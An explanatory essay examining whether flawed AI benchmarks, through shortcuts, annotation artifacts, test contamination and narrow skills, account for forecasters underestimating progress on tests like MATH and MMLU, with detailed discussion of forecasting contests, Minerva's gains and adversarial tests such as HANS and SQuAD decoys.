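# Were AI benchmarks easier than they looked? Weak tests as an explanation for fast AI progress

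## What does the explanation claim, and what would it predict?

Researchers measure AI progress largely with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. It might consist of a few thousand exam questions, scored by the share a system answers correctly. In the early 2020s, forecasters repeatedly expected much lower benchmark scores than AI systems soon achieved. One explanation is that the tests were weaker than they looked, so scores rose faster than the abilities they were meant to measure.

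### Benchmarks, scores and forecasts

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a well-known mathematics test, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to grade-school word problems, and the metric is exact match, which counts an answer only if it is identical to the stored one. The paper reviewed 445 benchmarks for large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, and found that 81.3% used exact matching at least in part. Multiple choice appeared in 40% of the benchmarks, and random guessing among four options earns a quarter of the points on average. Scores also depend on the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts during a test. The state of the art is the best score any system has reached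 on a benchmark by a given date.

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) points out that benchmarks only indirectly measure abstract qualities that have no definite metric. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. Benchmark designers often don't examine it, and only 53.4% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any evidence of construct validity.

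Researchers first came to trust benchmark scores in a narrower setting. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces benchmarking to speech recognition and machine translation in the 1980s, when the US defense research agency DARPA and IBM promoted shared datasets with a neutral referee. Those tests closely resembled the work the systems were meant to do. Later benchmarks were meant to measure much broader abilities. GLUE, a collection of language tasks, was presented as a step towards "general-purpose" language understanding, and researchers interpreted high scores as progress towards that goal. Raji and colleagues argue that no finite dataset can support such a broad claim.

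Forecasters rely on benchmark scores because a forecast needs a quantity that someone can look up on a set date, and ability can't be looked up that way. Even superforecasters, generalists with a strong measured record on earlier questions, need such a quantity. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett and Besiroglu challenged people who expected artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI with the full range of human abilities) within a few years, and they wrote several of the terms as benchmark scores. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December. Tom Adamczewski, who builds benchmarks at the research group Epoch AI, thinks people are "stuck with benchmarks" for as long as they want a quick way to compare new models. People still dispute how far a score can stand in for ability. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*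 notes that two people can expect the same scores and still disagree widely about when AGI will come, because one of them thinks the scores are weaker evidence of ability.

### Three routes to a high score

The explanation centers on score inflation, the gap between a model's score on a benchmark and its score on an equally hard test without the flaw in question. Inflation can arise in three ways.

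Suppose a reading test includes the passage "A woman is feeding ducks in a park", and a model must judge whether the statement "Nobody is feeding the ducks" is true, false or undecidable. People who write hundreds of false statements tend to use words like "nobody" and "never". A model that answers "false" whenever it meets such a word gets this item right without reading the passage. This is a shortcut, a way of getting the right answer without the skill the test is meant to measure. The use of these words in false statements is an annotation artifact, a pattern left by the people who wrote the items.

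Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the researchers changed the positions. It had learned where stars appear and nothing about their shape. At least three rules fit the original pictures, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), so scores on pictures of the same kind can't show which rule the network learned.

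Contamination is the presence of test questions, answers or close paraphrases in a model's training data. Suppose a test includes the question "A train leaves at 2:40 and arrives at 5:15. How many minutes does the journey take?", and a web page with the question and its answer, 155, was in the training data. The model can produce 155 from memory. If the arrival time is changed to 5:25, it may still answer 155 instead of 165. According to *Skill-Mix* (2023), outsiders struggle to measure contamination because training datasets are immense and developers rarely release them. The paper also describes a deliberate variant, "cramming for the leaderboard", in which a developer trains a model on material resembling the test, which existing strong models can generate from a handful of examples.

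The remaining possibility is that a test with no giveaways or leaks measures a real skill, but a narrower one than its name suggests. Imagine a test of "legal reasoning" that supplies a two-page lease and asks how many days' notice the tenant must give. A model can answer by finding clause 9, which reads "sixty days", but a lawyer would also have to notice if another clause contradicted it or a statute overrode the lease. Bean and colleagues give the real example of AIME, an American mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so success on them would not predict success with larger numbers.

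Training can narrow a skill further. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested in Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* that researchers inadvertently model their training exercises on the tests they want to do well on. He offered this conjecture as one of two possible explanations for why models with excellent scores still make elementary mistakes at work. He compared the resulting models to a student who becomes one of the best competitive programmers after 10,000 hours of practice, but will probably have a worse career than a student who does well after 100 hours.

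### Two readings of "easier than it looked"

The weak-tests explanation can mean two different things. The first is that scores overstate skill. A model might score 80% on a reading test but read much less well than that, because many of its points came from words that gave away the answer or from memory. The second is that the model has the skill the questions require, but they require less than people assumed.

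Only the first reading implies that progress was overstated, so only that reading is a reason to mark the score down. Someone who accepts the second should instead revise their idea of how hard the test was.

MATH, a set of competition-style problems from high-school mathematics, shows how the second reading could be true. In March 2021 the newsletter Import AI (2021) called it "unbelievably difficult", and models of the GPT-2 family scored at most 6.9%. In the newsletter's sample problem, a boy has one red, one green and one blue marble and three identical yellow ones. The task is to count the different pairs he can choose. There are seven, six of mixed colors and one of two yellows, and a patient twelve-year-old could list them. One item proves little about a whole test, and MATH contains much harder ones. Still, a model that works out the seven pairs has done some mathematics, however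 difficult people believed the test to be.

People can misjudge the consequences of a high score in the same way. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions that experts wrote so that a web search would not reveal the answers. Adamczewski said on Epoch AI's podcast that if someone had told him in 2020 that AI would solve such questions, he would have predicted much larger economic effects than there were when models scored around 50%. His colleague Greg Burnham replied that a high score had only ever supported the modest claim that the model can answer self-contained questions of that kind. Neither suggested that the models lacked this skill.

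The narrow-skill route can fit either reading. If a developer has trained a model heavily on one question format and its performance collapses outside that format, the score overstates the ability. If the model can find the right clause in any lease, the score is accurate and only the label "legal reasoning" is too broad.

### What the explanation needs

A weak test can explain a bad forecast only if the flaw was in the same test whose results forecasters got wrong, and was large enough to matter. An artifact in a reading test, for example, does not explain a wrong forecast about mathematics.

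The flaw must also have inflated scores by more as time went on. Suppose it added 5 points at both the start and the end of a period, compared with an equally hard test without the flaw. If the published score rose from 10% to 50%, the score without the flaw would have risen from 5% to 45%, which is also 40 points. A forecaster who started from the published 10% would already have included the extra 5 points. For inflation to explain half of the 40-point rise, it would have to grow by 20 points over the period.

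Lucky guesses raise scores but make improvement look smaller than it is. Suppose a model solves a share A of the questions and guesses correctly on a fixed share g of the rest. Its published score is then S = A + g(1 − A), which rises by only (1 − g) times the rise in A. With four options per question, g is 0.25, so a true improvement from 10% to 50% appears as a rise from 32.5% to 62.5%, which is 30 points instead of 40.

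So the explanation depends on inflation growing over time, which could plausibly happen in several ways. Newer models may pick up subtler cues, and Geirhos and colleagues argue that larger datasets still leave opportunities for shortcuts. Copies of a public test may also accumulate online, giving later models more chances to train on them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) add in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* that developers who repeatedly optimize against the same fixed test can fit their models to it even if the test never leaks.

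On the second reading, scores can rise steeply without being inflated. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* notes that a designer may have filled a test with tasks of similar difficulty. If 60 of 100 questions require about the same skill in algebra, a model slightly below that level fails most of them and a slightly better one passes most, so a small gain in skill raises the score sharply. The better model can really do the problems, and the mistake is treating every ten points as the same gain in skill.

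Finally, the explanation requires that forecasters did not allow for the weakness. They were predicting scores, so anyone who knows that a test leaks, or that its questions are simple, will forecast a higher score and may be exactly right. A weak test therefore explains their surprise only if they thought the test was strong. Import AI's verdict on MATH suggests that well-informed observers thought so of that test in 2021. Later forecasters were sometimes warier. In a survey of 421 people about AI progress in 2025, some respondents expected quick gains on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems from real projects, because many developers tune their models to it. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was 88% and the actual result was 80.9%, so there was no underestimate for any weakness in the test to explain.

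### Five predictions

If weak tests account for the surprise, five things should follow.

1. Scores fall on remade tests, and by more for newer models. A retest is a new test written to match an old one in content and difficulty, with questions the models cannot have seen. Points that came from memory disappear on it. The drop has to be larger for newer models because inflation has to have grown; if old and new models both lose 5 points, the climb between them stands. The second reading implies no drop at all, since an easy test rewritten at the same difficulty is still easy. Retests do have a blind spot. New star-and-moon pictures with the old layout leave the stars in their old corners, so a shortcut can survive the rewriting.

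2. Scores on tests that block shortcuts improve slowly. An adversarial test is one whose items are chosen or altered so that known shortcuts fail, as when the stars move to new positions. If shortcuts supplied most of the gains elsewhere, only the slower growth of the skill itself should remain. A low first score is weak evidence, because designers often select items precisely because current models get them wrong. The pace of improvement afterwards is more informative, although a fast rise could also mean that models had found new shortcuts.

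3. Hidden tests last longer than public ones. A test has lasted until saturation, the point at which the best models score near the ceiling and can no longer be told apart. Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation can reflect real mastery, so a short life is not proof of a flaw. But if leaked questions drive scores up, a public test should saturate sooner than a private one of similar age and difficulty. Secrecy does nothing about giveaway wording, and it does not stop a developer from training on similar material. This prediction mainly concerns contamination.

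4. Gains on one test do not go with gains on others, or with gains in real work. This follows from the narrow-skill route, and the complaint behind it is old. Raji and colleagues recall the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff's remark that legions of researchers had chased the best classifier of irises or mushrooms without any apparent effect on botany or mycology. The evidence can mislead in both directions. Scores may rise together because developers train for all the popular tests at once, while useful work may lag because firms are slow to adopt new tools, or because the test was easier than people assumed.

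5. Forecasts are too low for test scores but not for events without a test. No leaked answer key can raise a company's revenue. If the tests alone misled forecasters, their predictions of such events should show no consistent lean towards caution. They might even run too high, since anyone who took inflated scores at face value would expect large practical effects to follow. Both readings imply this, because both locate the error in the test. If forecasts of these events were too low as well, some of the surprise must have another source, and faster progress than forecasters expected is the obvious candidate.

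## Which benchmark forecasts were too low, and by how much?

The best-documented misses concern two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. If weak tests explain the surprise, the weakness has to be in these two.

### The two tests and what their authors expected

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, with 5,000 reserved for testing. A model must write a final answer, such as 2/3, rather than choose from options, and the answer must match the stored one apart from small differences of format. For a rough human comparison, the researchers gave 20 problems to six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18.

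Making models bigger seemed to help very little. A version of GPT-2 with 0.1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) scored 5.4%, and one 15 times larger reached the top score of 6.9%. That is a gain of about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, reaching 40% would take another 26 tenfold increases, to roughly the 10^35 parameters that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated. The largest model they tested, GPT-3, had 1.75 × 10^11. They concluded that large gains would need new algorithms. They also asked GPT-2 to write out a solution before answering, but its score dropped to 5.3%, perhaps because early mistakes led to errors in later steps.

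*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. Its 15,908 questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and come mostly from practice exams and other free material online. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, and the team estimated that experts in each subject would average about 89.8%. The team was unsure whether larger models alone would close the gap, and expected the test to be an "enduring and informative goalpost".

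They also had reasons to trust MMLU. Earlier tests came with large training sets of similar questions, from which models could learn annotation artifacts, but MMLU did not. If GPT-3 had memorized the questions, it should have done better in subjects where it could best predict their wording, and it didn't. So the people closest to both tests thought they were hard to pass without real skill, and the weak-tests explanation works only if forecasters thought so too.

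### The 2021 contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley computer scientist whose group had helped to create MATH and MMLU, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. The forecasters predicted the best AI scores on four benchmarks as of June 30 in each year from 2022 to 2025. The benchmarks were MATH, MMLU, a video-recognition test and a test of how well image classifiers withstand deliberate attempts to fool them. The results for 2022 were as follows.

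| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| CIFAR-10 under attack (robustness) | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

On MATH, forecasters expected a gain of about 6 points, and the actual gain was 43. Ajeya Cotra recounts in *Language models surprised us* (2023) that the forecasters had thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. Their forecast for June 2025 was 52%, and models came within two points of that three years early. Even that forecast had startled Steinhardt, who wrote in 2021 that he wasn't sure his own range for 2025 would have included 50%.

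The forecast for MMLU was 57.1% and the result was 67.5%, so the forecast was about 10 points too low. The miss looks modest partly because both scores include lucky guesses. Without them, the forecast would be about 43% and the result about 57%, a miss of about 14 points.

The 2022 forecast for MATH was too low only because a paper on Google's Minerva model reported a record score on June 29, 2022, one day before the deadline. Until then, the best published score was 6.9%, so if the paper had come out two days later, the forecast would have been too high. But the same forecasters predicted only 21% for June 2023, when the actual figure was 69.6%, so their forecast for that year would still have been too low.

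### Later rounds

Steinhardt made his own forecasts for the next round. In July 2022, in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, he gave medians of 73% for MATH and 82% for MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, made similar predictions, while the Hypermind medians at the time were 64.1% and 72.5%. The actual scores were 69.6% and 86.4%. On MATH, one year's experience was enough for some forecasters to stop underestimating progress, and Steinhardt and Metaculus slightly overestimated it.

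Steinhardt (2023), in *AI Forecasting: Two Years In*, ranked Metaculus and himself first, then AI experts, then superforecasters, and Hypermind last. The places of the experts and superforecasters are provisional because their forecasts came from a separate tournament that asked about 2024, not 2023, so he compared them with newer Metaculus forecasts. Superforecasters had given a 5% chance that MMLU scores in 2024 would exceed a certain level, while Metaculus later gave a 50% chance. Metaculus gave a 30% chance that scores would exceed the level to which the experts had given a 5% chance.

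That tournament, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in AI, biology, nuclear weapons or climate. They answered questions on threats to humanity, then read and challenged one another's reasoning before making final forecasts. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up by the organizers at the Forecasting Research Institute, covers 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. Three of them concerned benchmarks: MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long passages. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to the outcomes.

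| Benchmark | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |

All three scores were on the high side of the forecasts, even though the participants had had months to consider the Minerva result. The three results are not independent, since a better general-purpose model tends to raise all three scores, and an event with a 9% chance sometimes happens. Both groups gave even lower odds to AI performing at gold level at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad.

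The same forecasters overestimated progress on two other technologies. For 2024, superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed. General caution about new technology therefore can't explain why their AI forecasts were too low.

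In 2019 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus, of which 69 had clear answers by June 2023. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) checked where the true value fell in the predicted range for each of the 69. He found that forecasts overall didn't tend to be too high or too low, but that forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies, but by too little to rule out chance.

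The weak-tests explanation predicts this pattern, with forecasts too low for tests and not for anything else. But most of the other questions didn't measure what AI could do, which weakens the comparison. Prieto points out that the supercomputers in one set of questions mostly run scientific simulations, and that short-term counts of papers may follow conference deadlines. Most of the questions also closed before or very soon after ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared, too early for those models to have had much economic effect. Benchmark forecasts aren't always too low, either, since the median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high in the survey on 2025 that Epoch AI analyzed.

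### Why the MATH score jumped

*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) shows where Minerva's gains on MATH came from. Minerva was built from PaLM, a general language model with 540 billion parameters, which scored 8.8%. Further training on mathematical text raised the score to 33.6%. Letting the model answer each problem 64 times and submit its most common answer raised it to 50.3%.

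The mathematical text totaled 38.5 billion tokens (word fragments) and came from scientific papers and web pages containing formulas. The Minerva team kept the formulas when cleaning the web pages. Earlier developers had often removed them, so their training text might include an explanation of an equation but not the equation itself.

Majority voting submits the most common answer from a model's attempts, without using the answer key. It works because a problem has many wrong answers and usually only one right one. If a model reaches the right answer in 30% of its attempts and the rest are scattered over dozens of wrong answers, the right answer wins the vote even though the model is usually wrong.

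Minerva also wrote out its reasoning before each answer, a technique that had lowered GPT-2's score a year earlier. It is unknown how much this technique alone raised Minerva's score on MATH, but it had raised PaLM's score on the easier word problems of GSM8K by about 40 points, according to Steinhardt's 2022 post.

Increasing model size alone raised scores only a little. Extending the GPT-2 trend to 540 billion parameters gives a score of about 10%, close to PaLM's actual 8.8%. The comparison is rough because the GPT-2 models had been trained on MATH problems and PaLM had not. Still, it suggests that the trend predicted the effect of size fairly well. Forecasters who relied on it went wrong because developers changed the training text and the way models produced answers. Hendrycks and colleagues had expected progress to depend on new methods, which arrived within 16 months.

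None of these changes is a shortcut. A model would learn mathematics by training on mathematical text, and people also write out steps when they solve problems. Voting is more debatable, since a person taking an exam submits only one attempt. But voting only selects the answer the model already reaches most often, and without it the score would still have been 21 points above the forecast.

Memorized solutions would be a real shortcut, and Lewkowycz and colleagues looked for them in three ways, using a smaller version of Minerva with 62 billion parameters:

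- They took the 100 correctly solved problems on which the model's votes agreed most, and searched the mathematical web pages in its training data for them. Reading through the 250 closest passages, they found none of the problems.
- They rewrote 20 solved problems, changing either the wording or the numbers. The model showed no clear preference for the originals.
- They discarded answers that closely resembled the official solutions and recounted the votes. The score held up even when they removed fairly loose resemblances.

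Twenty problems is a small sample, and the search did not cover the general text on which PaLM was originally trained. But PaLM scored 8.8% after training on that text, so leaks in it are unlikely to explain the jump.

The team also checked correct answers by hand and found that about 8% rested on unsound reasoning, rising to 30% on the hardest problems. The model scored 27.6% with one answer per problem, so excluding the unsound answers would lower its score by about 2 points. The improvement also appeared on other tests. On 272 problems the team collected from MIT course materials, the largest model scored 30.8% with voting, compared with PaLM's 7.1%. It also scored 65% on Poland's national mathematics exam, where the previous year's national average was 57%.

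GPT-4 then raised the MATH score to 69.6% in 2023. Steinhardt put this gain at 18 points. He guessed that a larger and better-trained model added about 11 points and a form of practice added 8, while having less specialized mathematical training than Minerva took away 1. For the practice, the model wrote solutions to MATH's published training problems, and researchers trained it further on the solutions that reached the right answer. The contest rules allowed this, but it is the step most likely to have fitted a model to one test. The evidence on such practice is mixed. Lewkowycz and colleagues found that training directly on MATH problems helped PaLM considerably but did not help Minerva.

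The score excluded two methods that might have inflated it. A more elaborate way of choosing among answers would have added about 10 points in 2023, but its developers had trained it on data that the rules didn't allow. A version of GPT-4 that could run code reached 84.3% soon afterwards. In a comment on Steinhardt's 2023 post, one of MATH's creators objected that a short script can solve many competition problems by trying 1,000 candidate answers until one works. Such a search is much closer to a shortcut than anything in Minerva.

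The idea that MATH was easier than people assumed has better support. Matthew Barnett, who later downloaded the problems, argued in a comment on Cotra's post that many of them, perhaps most, need only routine application of a formula. He suspected that the students' scores reflected the time limit of three minutes per problem. Hendrycks and colleagues had described most of the problems as beyond routine methods, but the gold medalist in their own trial made only arithmetic errors, which favors Barnett's view. If he is right, forecasters misjudged the test, but the rise in scores was still real.

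Leaked test questions are harder to rule out for MMLU. Its record scores came from general-purpose models, Chinchilla in 2022 and GPT-4 in 2023, and the contest rules barred models trained specifically on its questions. But the questions came from free websites, so later models could have been trained on them by accident, and the 2020 check on GPT-3 doesn't show whether they were.

### The benchmark that went slower than forecast

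The robustness question used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories such as cats and airplanes. An attacker makes tiny changes to the pixels to cause a mistake, and the model gets a point only if it still names the right category. A model that recognizes cats by a faint texture instead of their shape will fail when the attacker alters the texture. The test penalizes some of the shortcuts that an ordinary image test rewards, so if weak tests explain fast AI progress, progress should be slow on a test like this. It was the only one of the four tests on which forecasters expected more progress than occurred.

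This is weak support, though, because the miss was under 4 points and within the range forecasters had thought plausible. The video test, which involved no attacker, also came out close to its forecast. Both large misses were on language models and both small ones were on vision, so unusually fast progress in language models would explain the results equally well.

### Flaws in the forecasts themselves

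Some of the error came from how the forecasts were collected rather than from the tests. Hypermind's software limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, which made surprising results look less likely than some of them believed. The limit helps explain why 50.3% appeared so improbable, but it explains less about why the central forecast was 12.7%. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score using software without such a limit. The score reached in 2022 was already around the 75th percentile of that 2026 forecast. Low pay may have mattered more on Hypermind, where prizes averaged about $20 per person for each question.

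Other forecasters overlooked published results. In the first stage of the persuasion tournament, superforecasters gave a 5% chance that MATH scores would exceed 55% by 2024, although Minerva had reached 50.3% at about the time they answered. They raised their forecasts sharply in the final stage. Steinhardt thinks the AI experts may have done better at first simply because they had already heard of Minerva.

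Seeing current scores may also have led forecasters to guess too low. In a comment on Steinhardt's 2023 post, a participant in both contests recalled that Hypermind displayed the current score beside each question, and suspected that this drew less informed forecasters towards low numbers. The MMLU forecast for 2023 is consistent with this. Chinchilla held the record at 67.5%, but Minerva beat it by 20 points on the scientific and mathematical subjects, which make up a third of the test. A model with the strengths of both would have scored about 74%, roughly 7 points above the record. Hypermind's forecast for a year later was 72.5%, which developers could have beaten by combining two methods they already had.

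## Could models score well without the skill being tested?

Shortcuts inflated scores on several well-known language tests of the late 2010s. Whether they can also explain the misses on MATH and MMLU depends on how shortcuts get into a test and whether stronger models gained more from them than weaker ones did.

### How test writers give away the answers

The best-studied case is natural language inference. A model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether, given the premise, the hypothesis is definitely true (entailment), possibly true (neutral) or definitely false (contradiction). Many researchers thought that doing this well would require solving most of language understanding. The two largest datasets were SNLI, with about 550,000 sentence pairs, and MultiNLI, with about 425,000.

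Crowdworkers, people who do short online tasks for small payments, wrote the hypotheses. In SNLI each worker saw the caption of a photograph and wrote one sentence of each kind. Workers wanted to finish quickly, and Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, traced the habits they seem to have fallen into:

- For a true sentence, workers replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal", or simply deleted words. In 8.8% of SNLI's true hypotheses, every word also appeared in the premise, against 0.2% of the others.
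- For a sentence that might be true, they added a plausible detail, often a purpose. These hypotheses tended to be longer.
- For a false sentence, they used words like "nobody" and "no", or put the people in the photograph to sleep, which contradicts almost any activity. They also wrote about cats, probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs.

The instructions may have encouraged some of this. The sample true sentence for the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" was "There are animals outdoors", and both "animals" and "outdoors" became signs of a true hypothesis.

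A model finds these habits by learning which words go with which label. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, measured how much a word w gives away about a label l:

p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w)

This is the share of hypotheses containing the word that have the label. For a word unrelated to the label, it would be about one third for each label in SNLI. "Nobody" appeared in 52 of the hypotheses counted, all of them contradictions, so its value for that label was 1. "Sleeping" appeared in 108, and 88% of those were contradictions. Of the hypotheses containing "tall", 93% were neutral. Each such word is rare, but a simple classifier can combine thousands of these clues. It learns a weight for every word and label, adds up the weights of the words in a sentence and chooses the label with the highest total. Training adjusts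 the weights to get more labels right.

### What a score without the premise proves

Gururangan and colleagues measured how much the giveaways helped by training a classifier on the hypotheses alone. Researchers call this a partial-input baseline, because the model gets only part of the input it should need. The classifier scored 67.0% on SNLI, where always choosing the most common label would score 34.3%. On MultiNLI it scored about 53%, compared with 35% for the most common label. Poliak and colleagues tried the same approach on ten datasets, using a neural network. It scored 69.0% on SNLI and beat the most common label on six of the ten datasets. The largest relative gains were on SNLI and MultiNLI, the only two for which people had made up the hypotheses.

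Other datasets contained different clues. In one, a program had produced many of the false items by replacing a word, which led to sentences like "That is the road the system works", so bad grammar was a clue to the answer. In another, the model scored 86.6% without the premise, while the best published system, which saw both sentences, had scored 80.6%. That dataset included statements like "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient", and people can tell which is more likely to be true without reading a premise. Poliak and colleagues put this in a separate category, since the model is using knowledge about the world. But its score still doesn't show that it can compare two sentences, which is the skill the test was meant to measure.

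A high score without the premise proves that a shortcut exists, but not that any other model uses it. The best of three leading models that Gururangan and colleagues examined scored 86.5% on SNLI, while a classifier that saw only the hypothesis scored 67%. The leading model might have reached all its correct answers by comparing the two sentences, or it might have relied on giveaways in the hypothesis for most of the items the classifier got right.

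Gururangan and colleagues split each test into easy items, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard items, which it got wrong. All three models did much worse on the hard items, and the researchers concluded that the field had overestimated its progress. The results on the main MultiNLI test set also show whether scores became more inflated as models improved.

| Model | All items | Hard items | Difference (points) |
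|---|---|---|---|
| DAM (2016) | 72.0% | 55.8% | 16.2 |
| ESIM (2017) | 74.1% | 59.3% | 14.8 |
| DIIN (2018) | 77.0% | 64.1% | 12.9 |

From the oldest model to the newest, the overall score rose by 5 points and the score on hard items by 8, so the difference between them shrank. It also fell on SNLI, from 15.3 points to 13.8. The hard items exaggerate the inflation for every model, because the giveaway words on many of them point to a wrong label. Scores on the easy items also had less room to rise, since they were already above 85%. But for weak tests to explain the progress, inflation would have to grow, and most of the improvement came on items where the known giveaways were no help.

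Another check is to take a model trained on both sentences and remove the premise. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) did this on MultiNLI. Three newer models, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, fell to between 35% and 36%, no better than always giving the most common label, while one older type of network still scored 45%. The newer models evidently weren't labeling items from the hypothesis alone, although a model may also fail because it wasn't trained on inputs with half missing. *AmericasNLI* (2021) found similar evidence on a version of the task in indigenous languages of the Americas. Models trained on hypotheses alone beat chance there too, reaching 44% at best, but nearly all the models did better with the premise.

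### Three adversarial tests from 2017 to 2019

Some shortcuts require the whole input, so removing part of it doesn't expose them. Researchers looked for these with adversarial tests, in which the suspected shortcut leads to a wrong answer. The results below are from models that are now many generations old.

| Test | Model | Original score | Adversarial score | People, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
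| SQuAD, one random added sentence | Average of 16 | 75.4 | 46.6 | 89.2 |
| SQuAD, the most damaging of several | Average of 16 | 75.4 | 36.4 | 79.5 |
| HANS, items where the shortcut fails | BERT | 84% (on MultiNLI) | 4% to 16% | 77% |
| Argument comprehension | BERT, best run | 77% | 53% | not tested |

SQuAD is a reading test of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, each answered by a phrase from the paragraph. Answers get partial credit for sharing words with the correct one. A model might do well by picking a phrase of the right type from the sentence that shares the most words with the question. Jia and Liang tested this in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017) by adding a decoy sentence to the end of the paragraph.

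They built the decoys in four steps. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", a program first changed key words, turning "ABC" into "NBC" and "domestic" into "foreign". It then took a stock false answer of the right grammatical type, "Central Park", and combined the two into the statement "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Finally, crowdworkers corrected the grammar and rejected any sentence that contradicted the true answer. A careful reader can ignore the decoy because it is about a different company and market.

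In the harsher version, the researchers tried up to five decoys and kept whichever produced the worst answer. This also makes people look worse than they are, since a person is likely to slip on one attempt out of five. With a single random decoy, people lost only 3.4 points, while the models lost an average of 29. When the researchers added ten words of gibberish, selected by repeatedly querying the model, four of the models fell further, to an average score of 6.7.

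Better models improved on the attacked questions too, but by less than on the originals. The simplest model scored 50.4 on the original questions and 30.4 with a random decoy. The model that did best on the original questions scored 81.1 and 49.8. That is a gain of about 31 points on the original questions but only about 19 with the decoy, so the gap between the two scores grew from 20 points to 31. The weak-tests explanation requires the gap to grow like this. The amount of growth varied with the design of the model, however. Another model scored 79.1 on the original questions and 55.3 with a decoy, gains of about 29 and 25 points over the simplest model.

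The HANS test set, introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019), checks for a different shortcut. The researchers suspected that models doing natural language inference assumed a hypothesis was true if all its words appeared in the premise. For the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", this gives the right answer if the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor", but the wrong one if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge". To build HANS, the researchers wrote 30 sentence templates and generated 1,000 items from each. The shortcut gives the right answer on half of the items.

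BERT, then one of the leading models, scored at least 95% on items where the shortcut gave the right answer. On items where the shortcut gave the wrong answer, BERT scored 16% when the hypothesis rearranged words from the premise, 4% when the hypothesis was an unbroken stretch of the premise, and 16% when it was a complete clause from the premise. Random guessing would have scored 50%. Crowdworkers also found the items harder than MultiNLI's, but they did equally well on both halves, so they weren't using the shortcut. Three linguists averaged 97%.

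This is strong evidence that BERT misunderstood the task, but it explains little of BERT's 84% on MultiNLI. McCoy and colleagues found that 2,419 of the 392,702 pairs in MultiNLI's training data (0.6%) had a hypothesis that used only words from the premise. The shortcut gave the right answer for 2,158 of them. If the test set had a similar mix, a model that used only this strict form of the shortcut would gain less than one point. Looser word overlap may have helped on more items.

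The argument test is the clearest case of inflated scores. Each item gives a claim, a reason, and two assumptions, only one of which connects the reason to the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct assumption is "Other search engines don't redirect to Google", and the alternative is that they all do. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the test, argued from early experiments that models could not solve it by looking at words and phrases. Untrained people averaged about 80%.

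Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, were surprised when BERT, in the best of 20 runs, scored 77% on a test of choosing which of two assumptions connects a reason to a claim. They found that "not" appeared in only one of the two assumptions in 64% of items, and choosing that one was right 61% of the time. Other common words also gave hints. When they trained BERT on the assumptions alone, without the reason or the claim, it still reached 71%.

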